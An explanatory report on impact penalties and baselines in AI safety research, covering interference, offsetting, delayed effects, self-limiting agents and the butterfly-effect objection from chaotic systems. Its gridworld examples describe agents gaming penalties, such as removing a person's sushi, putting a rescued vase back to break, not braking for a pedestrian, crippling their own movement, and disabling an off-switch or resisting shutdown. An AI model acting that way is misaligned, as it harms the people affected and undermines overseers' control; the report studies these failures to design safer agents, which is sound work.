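# Baselines for AI impact penalties in a chaotic world

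## Impact penalties and chaotic systems

An impact penalty is a number that designers subtract from an AI system's reward, and it grows with how much the system's actions change the world. It comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, and is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task does not call for. Researchers measure change against a baseline. Common baselines are the world as it was at the start and the world as it would be if the system had done nothing. The comparison is easy enough in a quiet room but much harder in a chaotic system such as the Earth's atmosphere, where tiny differences grow into large ones within weeks.

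### Why penalise change at all

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of research problems in the field, describes the standard example, a cleaning robot whose job is to move a box across a room. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way, even if it is working correctly, because the reward has no term for vases and breaking one doesn't lower it.

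The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also contains furniture that the robot could scratch and people it could bump into. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for such problems, argues that writing out every such constraint is laborious and brittle. A list also covers only the accidents that the designer thought of.

An impact penalty penalises change in general, whatever gets changed. Plenty of changes are good, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better, because the surroundings of a task often reflect what people prefer (somebody put the vase on that table). This seems right for a living room but weaker for a place that nobody has arranged or that is already in a bad state. The penalty is meant to make the robot favour the less disruptive of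 several ways to do its job, or keep it within a limited "budget" of impact, rather than stop it from having any effect.

Similar reasoning applies to more powerful systems, where the stakes are higher. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe the hope that avoiding large changes is an easier goal to give an AI than the full range of human values, and that a system with this goal would avoid catastrophes because catastrophes are large changes. They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate "and do nothing else", which is the condition an impact penalty is meant to specify.

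### The formula

The formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a program, or *agent*, that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, which includes facts such as where the robot stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. The agent chooses an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has attached to that action in that state. "Doing nothing" means taking a special action, the *noop* (for "no operation"), which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

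With an impact penalty, the agent's total reward at each step becomes

reward − β · d(actual state; baseline state)

The reward is for the action just taken. The deviation measure, d, gives the difference between the state that action led to and the comparison state as a number. The weight β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

A penalty is more flexible than a ban because the agent can still take an irreversible action if the reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible actions would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. Suppose instead that d counts broken objects, so that each one incurs a penalty of β. The short way across the room earns 10 points and breaks the vase, while a detour earns 9 because it takes longer. The detour scores better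 if β is above 1. If the robot can also earn 10 points for an omelette that takes three eggs, the penalty is 3β, and cooking scores better than standing still if β is below about 3.3. With β between 1 and about 3.3, the robot therefore avoids breaking the vase but still makes the omelette.

With β at 5, the robot stands in the kitchen and does nothing. Other kinds of penalties are also known to fail this way. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties for breaking checkable rules, tested the extreme case by keeping the penalty and removing the reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero in every training run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap". The workable range of β is also harder to find in a real task than in a kitchen with made-up points. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore adjusts the weight while the system runs instead of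 keeping it fixed, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

More important for this report, Krakovna and colleagues observe that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that each choice can cause its own problems.

One natural candidate for the deviation measure d is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. If returning is impossible, d takes its maximum value whether the robot has broken one vase or a hundred, so breaking the other ninety-nine adds no penalty. Naiff and Goel retell a case in which an AI finds that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If d measures displaced mass, killing every human being is a trivial deviation compared with that shift.

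The baseline matters just as much. If a resident breaks the vase while the robot is busy elsewhere, comparing the room with its state that morning shows one broken vase. Comparing it with what would have happened without the robot shows no difference. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises the side-effects literature as defining a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action, and penalising departures from it. It adds that the baseline is used to measure impact and is not a standard of how well the agent ought to perform.

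Naiff and Goel list a further ingredient that the simple formula doesn't show, a model for predicting what an action will do. Once the robot has acted, nobody can observe the world in which it did nothing, so somebody (usually the agent) has to work out what that world would have been like. This is easy in the room with the vase but extremely hard in some systems.

### How small differences grow

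In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the present grow exponentially into large differences later. This property is also called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* illustrates it by treating every possible condition of the atmosphere as a point in a vast space, so that the weather over time traces a path. In a chaotic system, two paths that start very close together tend to separate exponentially until they are in quite different regions. Such a system can be completely deterministic and still unpredictable, because nobody knows its present state exactly.

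According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no intelligence, human or artificial, can plan a pinball shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. Averages and other statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable even when its details are not.

The arithmetic is short. Call the initial difference δ and the growth rate λ (lambda). After a time t the difference is about

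δ · e^(λt)

Let Δ be the size at which the difference begins to matter. Setting the expression equal to Δ, dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

If differences in a process double at every step, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. A difference of one millionth then takes about 20 steps to reach a full size of 1, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and 13.8 divided by 0.69 is about 20. After ten steps the difference is still only about a thousandth, and an observer might reasonably conclude that little is happening. After ten more it reaches full size, and the formula stops applying because two states cannot become more unlike than two states picked at random.

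Because of the logarithm, shrinking the initial difference delays divergence very little. A difference of a billionth is a thousand times smaller than one of a millionth, but it needs only about ten more doublings to grow to the same size.

### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Small differences in the atmosphere double roughly once a day. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from pairs of almost identical starting conditions. The differences shrank a little at first, then doubled about once a day from day 3 until they levelled off. At that rate, a difference of one millionth becomes a different weather pattern in about three weeks.

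The European weather centre ECMWF began issuing machine-learning forecasts in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts their errors 5 to 15% below those of its physics-based system for most variables, out to 15 days. Weeks 3 and 4 remain very difficult to forecast, and forecasters call the stretch from two weeks to two months the "predictability desert". In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year each and found that many became unstable, drifted or lost the seasonal cycle. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *S2S-JEPA* that the slowly varying part of the weather is what remains predictable in the desert, and their model does well by forecasting only that part.

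Could better measurements push the limit back indefinitely? With pure exponential growth they could, at a steep price per day. But the atmosphere seems to be worse than that. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose 1972 talk asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz noted that errors in large storm systems double in about three days, errors in single clouds faster, and errors in small eddies faster still. Suppose that a model forecasts well for 7 days, and that each halving of its grid reveals motions whose errors double twice as fast. The first halving then adds only 3½ days, the next 1¾, and so on:

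7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

Infinitely fine detail would only double the forecast range. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. Because of this effect, the simple formula overestimates how long small disturbances take to catch up with larger ones.

Small disturbances catch up in this way in physics-based simulations, but not in most AI weather models. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models. The AI models were chaotic, but their errors grew at one steady rate regardless of size, probably because their training data leave out small, fast motions. In a simplified test system, leaving these out made λ about eight times smaller, which makes the waiting time about eight times longer by the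 formula above. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, but the models reproduced the rapid initial growth poorly. An agent that used such a model to predict the world without its action would probably expect that world to diverge from the actual one later than it really would.

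The two-week figure is disputed. Vonich and Hakim list earlier estimates of about 15, 17, 20 and 23 days, depending on region and method. They searched for the starting conditions that would have given GraphCast the best forecasts for 2020, and got useful skill out to 27.5 days. They suspect that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. However, the search required knowing how the weather had turned out. Most of the gain also disappeared when they fed the improved starting conditions to another model, so part of it came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. Even at face value, the result extends the horizon only to about a month.

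How quickly a small disturbance reaches the large scales also depends on that day's weather. *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* compares simulations of dry and moist air. In dry air, reducing the initial error keeps improving the forecast. In moist air with strong convection (the rising motion that builds thunderclouds), further reductions help less and less. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) describes the butterfly effect as intermittent. Forecasters can often tell when it will occur by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and watching how fast they diverge.

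Some meteorologists, including Pielke, Shen and Zeng in *Butterfly effects* (2024), argue that friction between molecules damps out a motion as small as a wingbeat long before it could affect the weather in Texas. Palmer replied, in a piece also titled *Butterfly effects* (2024), that no rigorous proof existed either way and that large circulations might be sensitive even to single molecules. Pielke and colleagues do not deny sensitive dependence as such. They object that a wingbeat is too small a trigger, so their argument may not apply to something as large as a delivery van or a factory.

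Naiff and Goel extend the argument beyond the weather. If someone lifts a finger, the weather changes, and a couple may then conceive a child a few seconds later than they otherwise would have. A different person is born, with a different life and different effects on everybody else. An impact penalty is supposed to distinguish a robot that walks around a vase from one that walks through it, but both robots move the air. If nearly every action changes the weather, it is unclear what "compared with doing nothing" measures.

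## The three baselines in a predictable world

In a world without chaos, "compared with doing nothing" has two clear meanings, because an agent can do nothing from the start or only from now on. These give two of the three standard baselines, and the third is the starting state. Each baseline leads agents into some kind of bad behaviour even when every prediction is perfect, so a change meant to deal with chaos can easily bring back one of these faults.

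### Definitions

Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t and s′ₜ the baseline state, so that the penalty at that step is β · d(sₜ; s′ₜ). Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the noop, and Nᵗ(s) the state after t noops in a row, starting from s. This notation is adapted from *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper the penalty formula comes from.

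- Starting-state baseline: s′ₜ = s₀
- Inaction baseline: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ = Nᵗ(s₀)
- Stepwise inaction baseline: s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ = N(sₜ₋₁)

The superscript in brackets is the step at which the agent stops acting. At step 10, the starting-state baseline is the room as it was when someone switched the agent on. The inaction baseline is the room as it would be after ten steps with an idle agent in it. The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the room at step 9, including everything the agent had done by then, and adds one idle step.

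The starting state is the easiest baseline to obtain, since the agent only has to remember it. The inaction baseline requires simulating a world that nobody has observed since step 0. The stepwise baseline requires simulating only one step, from a state the agent has just seen. Naiff and Goel describe the inaction baseline as requiring counterfactual reasoning about a past that did not happen, whereas an agent needs only causal reasoning about the future to predict what follows if it stops now.

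Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline, the newest of the three, in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They pointed out that each baseline makes an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does.

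### The sushi belt

The starting-state baseline penalises changes that the agent did not cause. For example, once the hands of a clock move, the room differs from s₀. The penalty gives the agent a reason to prevent such changes if it can.

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one cell to the right after every action, and a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. The agent can push the dish off the belt by stepping into its cell, but it earns no reward for doing so.

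Suppose that the dish reaches the person at step 5 of a 20-step episode, and that d is 1 at every step where the condition of the dish (there or eaten) differs from the baseline. With the starting-state baseline, an agent that leaves the dish alone receives a penalty of β at each step from 5 to 20, or 16β in total. An agent that takes the dish off the belt receives no penalty, so taking away the person's lunch is the better choice however small β is. With the inaction baseline, the dish in the comparison world is also eaten at step 5, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone and a penalty of 16β for taking it.

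This behaviour is interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for it, which removes the task reward, so that only the penalty is left, and checks whether doing nothing is the best the agent can do. If something else scores higher, the penalty itself gives the agent a reason to interfere. Both inaction baselines pass this test in a deterministic world, because an idle agent's actual state matches its baseline state at every step, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible.

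### The rescued vase

In a variant of this example, the belt carries a vase instead of the sushi. The vase falls off the end and breaks unless the agent takes it off in time, which earns the agent 50 points. Everything else stays the same.

In the inaction baseline the vase breaks at step 5, because nobody rescues it. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it in safety, its world differs from the baseline at every step from 5 to 20, and it ends with 50 − 16β. It can do better by rescuing the vase, collecting the 50 points and putting the vase back on the belt. If the vase then breaks at step 8, the two worlds differ only at steps 5, 6 and 7, and the total is 50 − 3β. An agent that never touches the vase gets 0.

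With these numbers, no value of β saves the vase. When β is below about 16.7, the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back, and above that it doesn't rescue it at all. Putting the vase back is called offsetting, and it is a stranger fault than interference because the agent undoes what it was rewarded for.

The starting-state baseline causes no trouble here, because the vase was whole at the start and the task is to keep it that way. The stepwise baseline also removes the problem. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gets no penalty for keeping it off and avoids none by putting it back. Turner and colleagues add that the stepwise comparison avoids penalizing a single action repeatedly, which is where the 16β came from.

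Offsetting depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. A measure that counts only what has become impossible does not penalise the rescue, because the agent can still break the vase. If the measure also counts how many steps it takes to reach a state, the agent again has an incentive to offset the rescue, because breaking the vase takes a few steps.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

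The stepwise baseline also has a flaw, because it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a tall building at step 1 and it hits the pavement at step 4. At step 1 the vase is in the air, while in the baseline it is still in the agent's hand. It is whole in both, so a measure that counts broken objects gives a difference of zero. At step 4 the vase breaks, but it also breaks in the baseline, which starts from the state at step 3, when the vase was just above the ground, and has the agent do nothing for one step. The difference is zero again, so the agent is never penalized for breaking the vase.

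The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing. At each step the agent runs two of them, one from the state that its action has produced and one from the baseline state. It then compares them at matching times:

Nᵏ(sₜ) with Nᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

At step 1, the rollout from the actual state has a broken vase after three more steps, while the rollout from the baseline still has a whole one, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go. At steps 2, 3 and 4, the vase breaks in both rollouts, so there is no further penalty.

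Rollouts can greatly change the size of a penalty. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be off after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. They measure impact by how much reward the agent could still obtain under other reward functions, here one that gives 1 point for every step the agent is on. The penalty for disabling the switch now is only 1 if the comparison is with one idle step, because an agent that waits could still disable the switch a step later. It is 1/(1 − γ) if the comparison is with actual shutdown, where γ is the agent's discount factor for future rewards. Their experiments use γ = 0.996, which makes the penalty 250.

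A rollout has to be long enough to include the effect. Naiff and Goel list the choice of time window as a separate problem, because the agent receives no penalty for damage that occurs after the window ends. A few steps are enough in a small grid, but some real-world effects take years, and a longer rollout requires a better model.

### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested the belt worlds with tabular Q-learning. In this simple method, the agent keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the table by trial and error. They gave each agent a score it could not see, which was 50 if the person got the sushi or the vase stayed whole, and 0 otherwise.

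The first version of the paper averaged five runs per setting. In those runs, agents with an inaction baseline left the sushi alone, apart from a few accidental bumps, while agents with a starting-state baseline took it off the belt. In the vase world, the starting-state agents scored close to 50, and an agent that combined the inaction baseline with a simple distance between states scored 0. That agent rescued the vase and put it back when β was below a certain value, and left it to fall when β was higher, as in the arithmetic above.

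The 2019 revision added the stepwise baseline, used 20 random seeds and tuned the weight β by grid search, which means trying a list of values and keeping the best. A poorly chosen weight is therefore unlikely to explain the failures. Krakovna summarised the results in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Comparison with the starting state produced interference in the sushi world, and both inaction baselines avoided it. In the vase world, inaction from the start led to offsetting when the measure took account of the number of steps needed to reach a state, but the stepwise baseline did not.

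Turner and colleagues found the same pattern with their own deviation measure. They changed one design choice at a time and tested each variant in five small worlds. The agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. The agent with the baseline of inaction from the start put a rescued vase back on the belt. Only the full version, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, passed all five tests. This is useful confirmation, although they took the vase world from Krakovna and colleagues, and each of these worlds was designed to isolate a single incentive. The experiments show that a learning or planning agent will act on these incentives, but they provide little evidence of how often the same situations would arise in a warehouse or an office.

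The inaction baseline for all of these agents came from a perfect simulator, which could run the grid forward without the agent and compute exactly where the sushi would be. No real agent has such a simulator, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that assuming one is not realistic in general.

Krakovna and colleagues relaxed the assumption somewhat in their later work. In the 2020 experiments, they let the agent learn what the noop does from its own experience, and had it assume that nothing changes in states where it had never tried the noop. The results were similar to those with an exact model. These agents earned a bonus for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks. They interfered with the sushi once per episode on average without a baseline, and never with one. When a neural network estimated the bonus instead, they interfered 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and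 0.05 times with one.

A grid world has few states, and the same action in the same state always has the same result, so an agent can memorize the result of every action. In a chaotic world, the agent never meets exactly the same state twice, and even a small error in its model eventually ruins its simulation of what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Randomness alone causes difficulty. In the 2020 paper's example, a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen when it would have happened anyway, and should avoid breaking the vase itself the other nine times. It therefore needs to know which case it is in, and it can't learn that from an average over both. In a simulator, a programmer can solve this by fixing the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its chance events, so that those events turn out the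 same way in the actual world and the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would do this outside a simulation.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The noop has been harmless so far, but it is dangerous for a car on a winding road, because an agent that stops steering will leave the road at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the default outcome is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash as well. A deviation measure that counts every difference could even penalize the agent for staying on the road.

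Inaction from the start avoids this only if the agent starts from a parked car, which stays parked when nobody drives it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that takes over from a human driver on the highway. The car is already moving in s₀, so doing nothing from the first step ends in a crash.

Rollouts have the same weakness because they assume that the agent takes one action and then never acts again. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent plans to jump and land safely, but its rollout leaves out the landing because landing takes further actions. They suggest using rollouts in which the agent follows its current plan instead of staying idle.

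Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe course of action, and the car example shows that doing nothing often isn't safe. Krakovna and colleagues think a baseline need not be safe, but should filter out whatever the agent did not cause. If things go badly while the agent does nothing, they don't count that as the agent's side effect. Their position is reasonable for a cleaning robot in a house where somebody else leaves the stove on, but much harder to accept for a driver, because everyone in the car relies on the agent to keep steering.

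A safer default for the car would be a policy that follows the road smoothly and comes to a stop. But designers would have to write one such policy for cars, another for cranes and another for insulin pumps, and the appeal of an impact penalty was that it would spare them this case-by-case work. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a system that has no noop. It could mean switching the agent off, but even a switched-off robot in a doorway can change what people do.

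### The open door and the half-built reactor

In 2019 the stepwise baseline with rollouts looked like the best choice because it avoided interference and offsetting while still detecting the falling vase. Krakovna changed her mind a year later because of an example involving a door.

An agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollouts predict this, so the agent receives a penalty of β for the vase when it opens the door, and it can't do its task without incurring that penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default future, so walking away adds no further penalty. The agent leaves the door open because closing it takes an extra step and, with a measure that counts every difference, adds another penalty of β for keeping the vase whole, which now deviates from the default.

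When the baseline is inaction from the start, the penalty compares the house with one where the door stayed shut and the vase is whole. An agent that lets the vase break keeps being penalized for it, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. Closing the door is also offsetting, but of a desirable kind.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) gives a version with worse consequences. An agent driving a car must accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then continues at constant speed unless the agent brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. After that, the collision is the default outcome, so under the stepwise baseline the agent has no reason to brake.

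The half-built nuclear plant has the same structure as the door example, and Krakovna called the two equivalent on AXRP. An agent has built enough that the plant will soon start running, but has not yet added the safety features. If the agent stops now, radiation will leak. The stepwise baseline therefore includes the leak, and adding the safety features counts as a departure from the baseline. Many useful tasks have a dangerous middle stage, and all of them will have this problem.

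The stepwise baseline takes the agent's past actions as given, which prevents offsetting but also gives the agent no incentive to clean up after them. A baseline that still compares against the original world encourages the agent to close the door, but also to put the vase back on the belt. Neither baseline accounts for whether an effect was part of the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, while keeping the vase whole was the purpose of the rescue.

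Krakovna proposes keeping inaction from the start as the baseline and rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, rather than once for the rescue. In the earlier example, suppose this reward is r per step. After step 5, keeping the vase safe is worth r − β per step and a broken vase is worth 0, so the agent keeps the vase safe if r is larger than β. The one-off reward was a poor design in any case. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version of the vase world, the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

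If the designer cannot change the reward in this way, the same post suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. The rescue then becomes part of the new default, while a door the agent opened on the way to a reward does not. This method requires rewards that are rare and mark real completion, and it still requires rollouts at each restart and at the end.

Lindner and colleagues doubt the reward-based repair. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for the finished state may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects of getting there. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns its reward a little at a time. An agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done also has a new reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and suggest using a causal model to work out which events follow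 from completing the task, so that the agent leaves those alone and may undo the rest.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a further difficulty. If an AI cures cancer, the point of the cure is everything people go on to do with their longer lives, and no designer can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and said she did not know which baseline was right.

Naiff and Goel consider a partial compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over that stretch only. The agent could close a door that it opened a minute ago, but it would have no incentive to reverse a change from last year that other people may now depend on. The penalty would still miss damage that appears after the stretch ends.

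### Agents that pay to limit themselves

Another fault, time inconsistency, appears when the deviation measure depends on what the agent could do. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent can be exploited because it can repeatedly lose reward to its environment and get nothing in return.

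In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The direct route to blue takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of red, while the detour takes 46 steps and stays at least 7 squares away. If the value of reaching red shrinks by a tenth with each step of distance, it is about 0.48 from 7 squares away and 0.73 from 3, so the direct route noticeably changes the robot's ability to reach red and therefore incurs a penalty.

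Now suppose the robot temporarily disables its own ability to move south, toward the red button. It incurs a single penalty for this, and can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because none of its steps brings the red button within reach. With suitable numbers, this scores better than either route that leaves the ability intact. The robot was never going to move south, so losing that ability affects only how the penalty is calculated.

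The argument covers all three baselines, although the title mentions only two. Armstrong first makes it for stepwise inaction, then extends it to the starting state and to inaction from the start. In those last two cases, the idle robot stays 7 squares from the red button, and the real robot gains by making sure it can't reach the button any sooner than the idle one could.

Changing the baseline will not fix the problem, which appears under every baseline and comes from measuring impact by the agent's own abilities. If the penalty depends only on the states of the world, it works like any other reward, and an agent gains nothing by restricting its own actions. Even then, the agent might get a similar result by changing the world, for instance by locking a gate between itself and the red button.

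## The butterfly-effect objection, premise by premise

The faults described so far appear in an orderly world where the agent predicts everything correctly. Chaos raises a more basic worry, that the penalty will be nearly the same whatever the agent does. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Almost any action eventually changes a great many things, including things people care about.
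2. An impact penalty counts the difference between the actual history and the baseline history.
3. So every action except doing nothing gets nearly the same high penalty.
4. A penalty like that cannot tell careful actions from disastrous ones.

In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) gave an early version of the objection by trying out two simple measures of impact. One counts the particles that an action influences. A one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and a sneeze has some tiny effect on atoms in distant galaxies. Every action therefore influences every particle that its gravity will reach, so the count is useless. The other measure adds up how far the particles move. This gives little weight to a sneeze's pull on the Moon, but if the universe contains even one process with butterfly effects, the sneeze eventually moves a great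 many particles a long way. An agent intelligent enough to know this would rate every plan as high-impact, so the dangerous ones would not stand out.

Daniel Filan's 2019 argument starts with the waste heat of a computer. The heat moves air molecules, which later changes the weather. The computer also changes when people do things, perhaps because they are waiting for a program to finish or because the computer is directing a city's traffic. They then meet different people and have different children. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) write in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the fundamental challenge for the whole approach is that everything done or not done has an impact.

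### Do small actions change anything that matters?

People don't care where air molecules are, so the argument works only if small actions also change something they do care about. Filan's chain has two routes to such a change, and the one through traffic doesn't involve the weather. The dispute over whether friction damps out a butterfly's wingbeat therefore makes little difference here.

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) quantifies how traffic can change who is conceived. About 200 million sperm compete to fertilise an egg, and a delay of a few milliseconds probably changes which one succeeds. Anyone who drives to the supermarket slightly speeds up or slows down many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. The paper assumes that a person has one child in a lifetime on average, and estimates that an action has probably altered a conception once it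 has affected 700,000 days of people's lives.

That threshold looks too high. A life of 80 years has about 29,000 days, so one child per life means one conception for every 29,000 days. (Eighty years is also about 700,000 hours, which may be where the figure comes from.) Suppose a delivery robot delays 1,000 people at a junction. If only that day changes, the expected number of altered conceptions is about 0.03. If each person's later days also change slightly, which MacAskill and Mogensen find plausible, the total reaches 29,000 person-days in about a month. Reaching their higher figure takes less than two years. Some delays will disappear, for instance when a driver would have had to wait at the next red light anyway, but the argument requires only one that persists.

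The changes then multiply, because a different child grows up to delay other people. Some of the consequences are serious. MacAskill and Mogensen cite estimates that an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three accidents in a thousand are fatal, which makes about one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. Once there are a hundred drivers who otherwise would not have existed, their existence has probably caused one person's death and prevented another's.

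MacAskill and Mogensen nevertheless call chaos theory a red herring in this debate. Sensitive dependence on small causes also occurs in systems that are not chaotic. Chaotic systems are often disordered in their details but ordered on a large scale, which can make them more robust to small disturbances than other systems.

History seems to have some of this large-scale order too. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection independently, so the theory would probably have appeared without either of them, although nobody else would have written Darwin's letters. A delivery robot can change who is born in Leeds next spring, but it will not noticeably change the birth rate or make July colder than January. The premise is therefore true of a great many things, including who lives and who dies, but not of everything.

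### What exactly does the penalty compare?

The second premise holds only for some deviation measures. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article from a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, considers a penalty proportional to

E[ ‖ (o | π₀) − (o | πₖ) ‖ ]

Here o is the outcome, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and πₖ is the plan under consideration. The double bars denote the distance between two outcomes, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about.

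With this measure, the agent calculates distances first and then averages them, and the order affects the result. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts, each equally likely, and any action randomly redraws the coast. The distance is 1 if the hurricane strikes different coasts in the worlds with and without the action, and 0 otherwise. The coasts differ nine times out of ten, so the expected distance is 0.9. Yet each coast has a one-in-ten chance of being hit whether or not the agent acts, so an agent that compared the two sets of probabilities instead would find no difference.

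Armstrong had already made this point in 2012, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, also using a hurricane as the example. An agent that directly estimates the difference between the two worlds knows that the difference is large, even if it has no idea where the storm will strike. An agent that estimates each world separately and then subtracts one estimate from the other doesn't have this problem.

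The philosopher Barry Loewer described the butterfly effect as a wingbeat changing the *probability* of a storm, but Park argues that this misreads the mathematics of chaos. If Park is right, the objection counts against penalties that compare single histories, and critics need a separate argument against penalties that compare probabilities.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced test environments with chaotic dynamics, takes a compatible view for practical reasons. In such an environment, the world without the agent's actions is a distribution of possible states, so a single-state baseline does not apply.

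Other measures compare what the agent could still do in each world, and two worlds with entirely different storms may offer it the same options. Measuring how hard it is to return to the baseline state does not avoid the objection, though. Krakovna and colleagues already criticise that measure for penalising one broken vase as much as a hundred. In a chaotic world the agent can never return to exactly the baseline state, so walking across the room and burning down the house both get the maximum penalty.

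### Paralysis and permissiveness

Even if a measure does compare histories, its penalty takes time to level off. A robot crossing a room hardly changes the weather in the first few days, so a penalty that covered only those days could distinguish a careful robot from a clumsy one, but it would miss every harm that takes longer to appear.

The objection also depends on which actions the world is sensitive to. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If only atypical actions set off chaotic changes, a high penalty on them does little damage, because the agent can do its ordinary work without them. But the atmosphere is also sensitive to typical actions such as moving.

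Filan made the objection concrete in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a 2019 list of situations for checking proposed penalties. An AI has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the building normally, or bring about a new ice age, which cools the building more efficiently and disturbs the air molecules just as much. Suppose the rewards are 0, 10 and 12, and consider two deviation measures:

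| Choice | Reward | Deviation: air molecules only | Deviation: air molecules plus climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Start an ice age | 12 | 1 | 6 |

With the molecules-only measure, normal cooling scores 10 − β and the ice age scores 12 − β. The ice age is always ahead by 2, so no value of β makes the agent cool the building normally. The agent freezes the planet if β is below 12 and does nothing if β is above 12.

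This example contains two failures. *Paralysis* means that doing nothing always scores best, because it is the only option that avoids the penalty. *Permissiveness* means that harm done through a system the agent has already disturbed adds nothing to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma: the agent acts only if the penalty weight is small, but then it may cause real damage.

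The second measure shows that one of the two failures can occur without the other. Normal cooling now scores 10 − β and the ice age scores 12 − 6β, so the agent behaves well for any β between 0.4 and 10. Every action still gets the same penalty for disturbing the air, but the ice age gets an additional penalty for changing the climate. So "cannot tell careful from disastrous" doesn't follow from "nearly the same high penalty", since even a small gap between two penalties can be enough to tell them apart.

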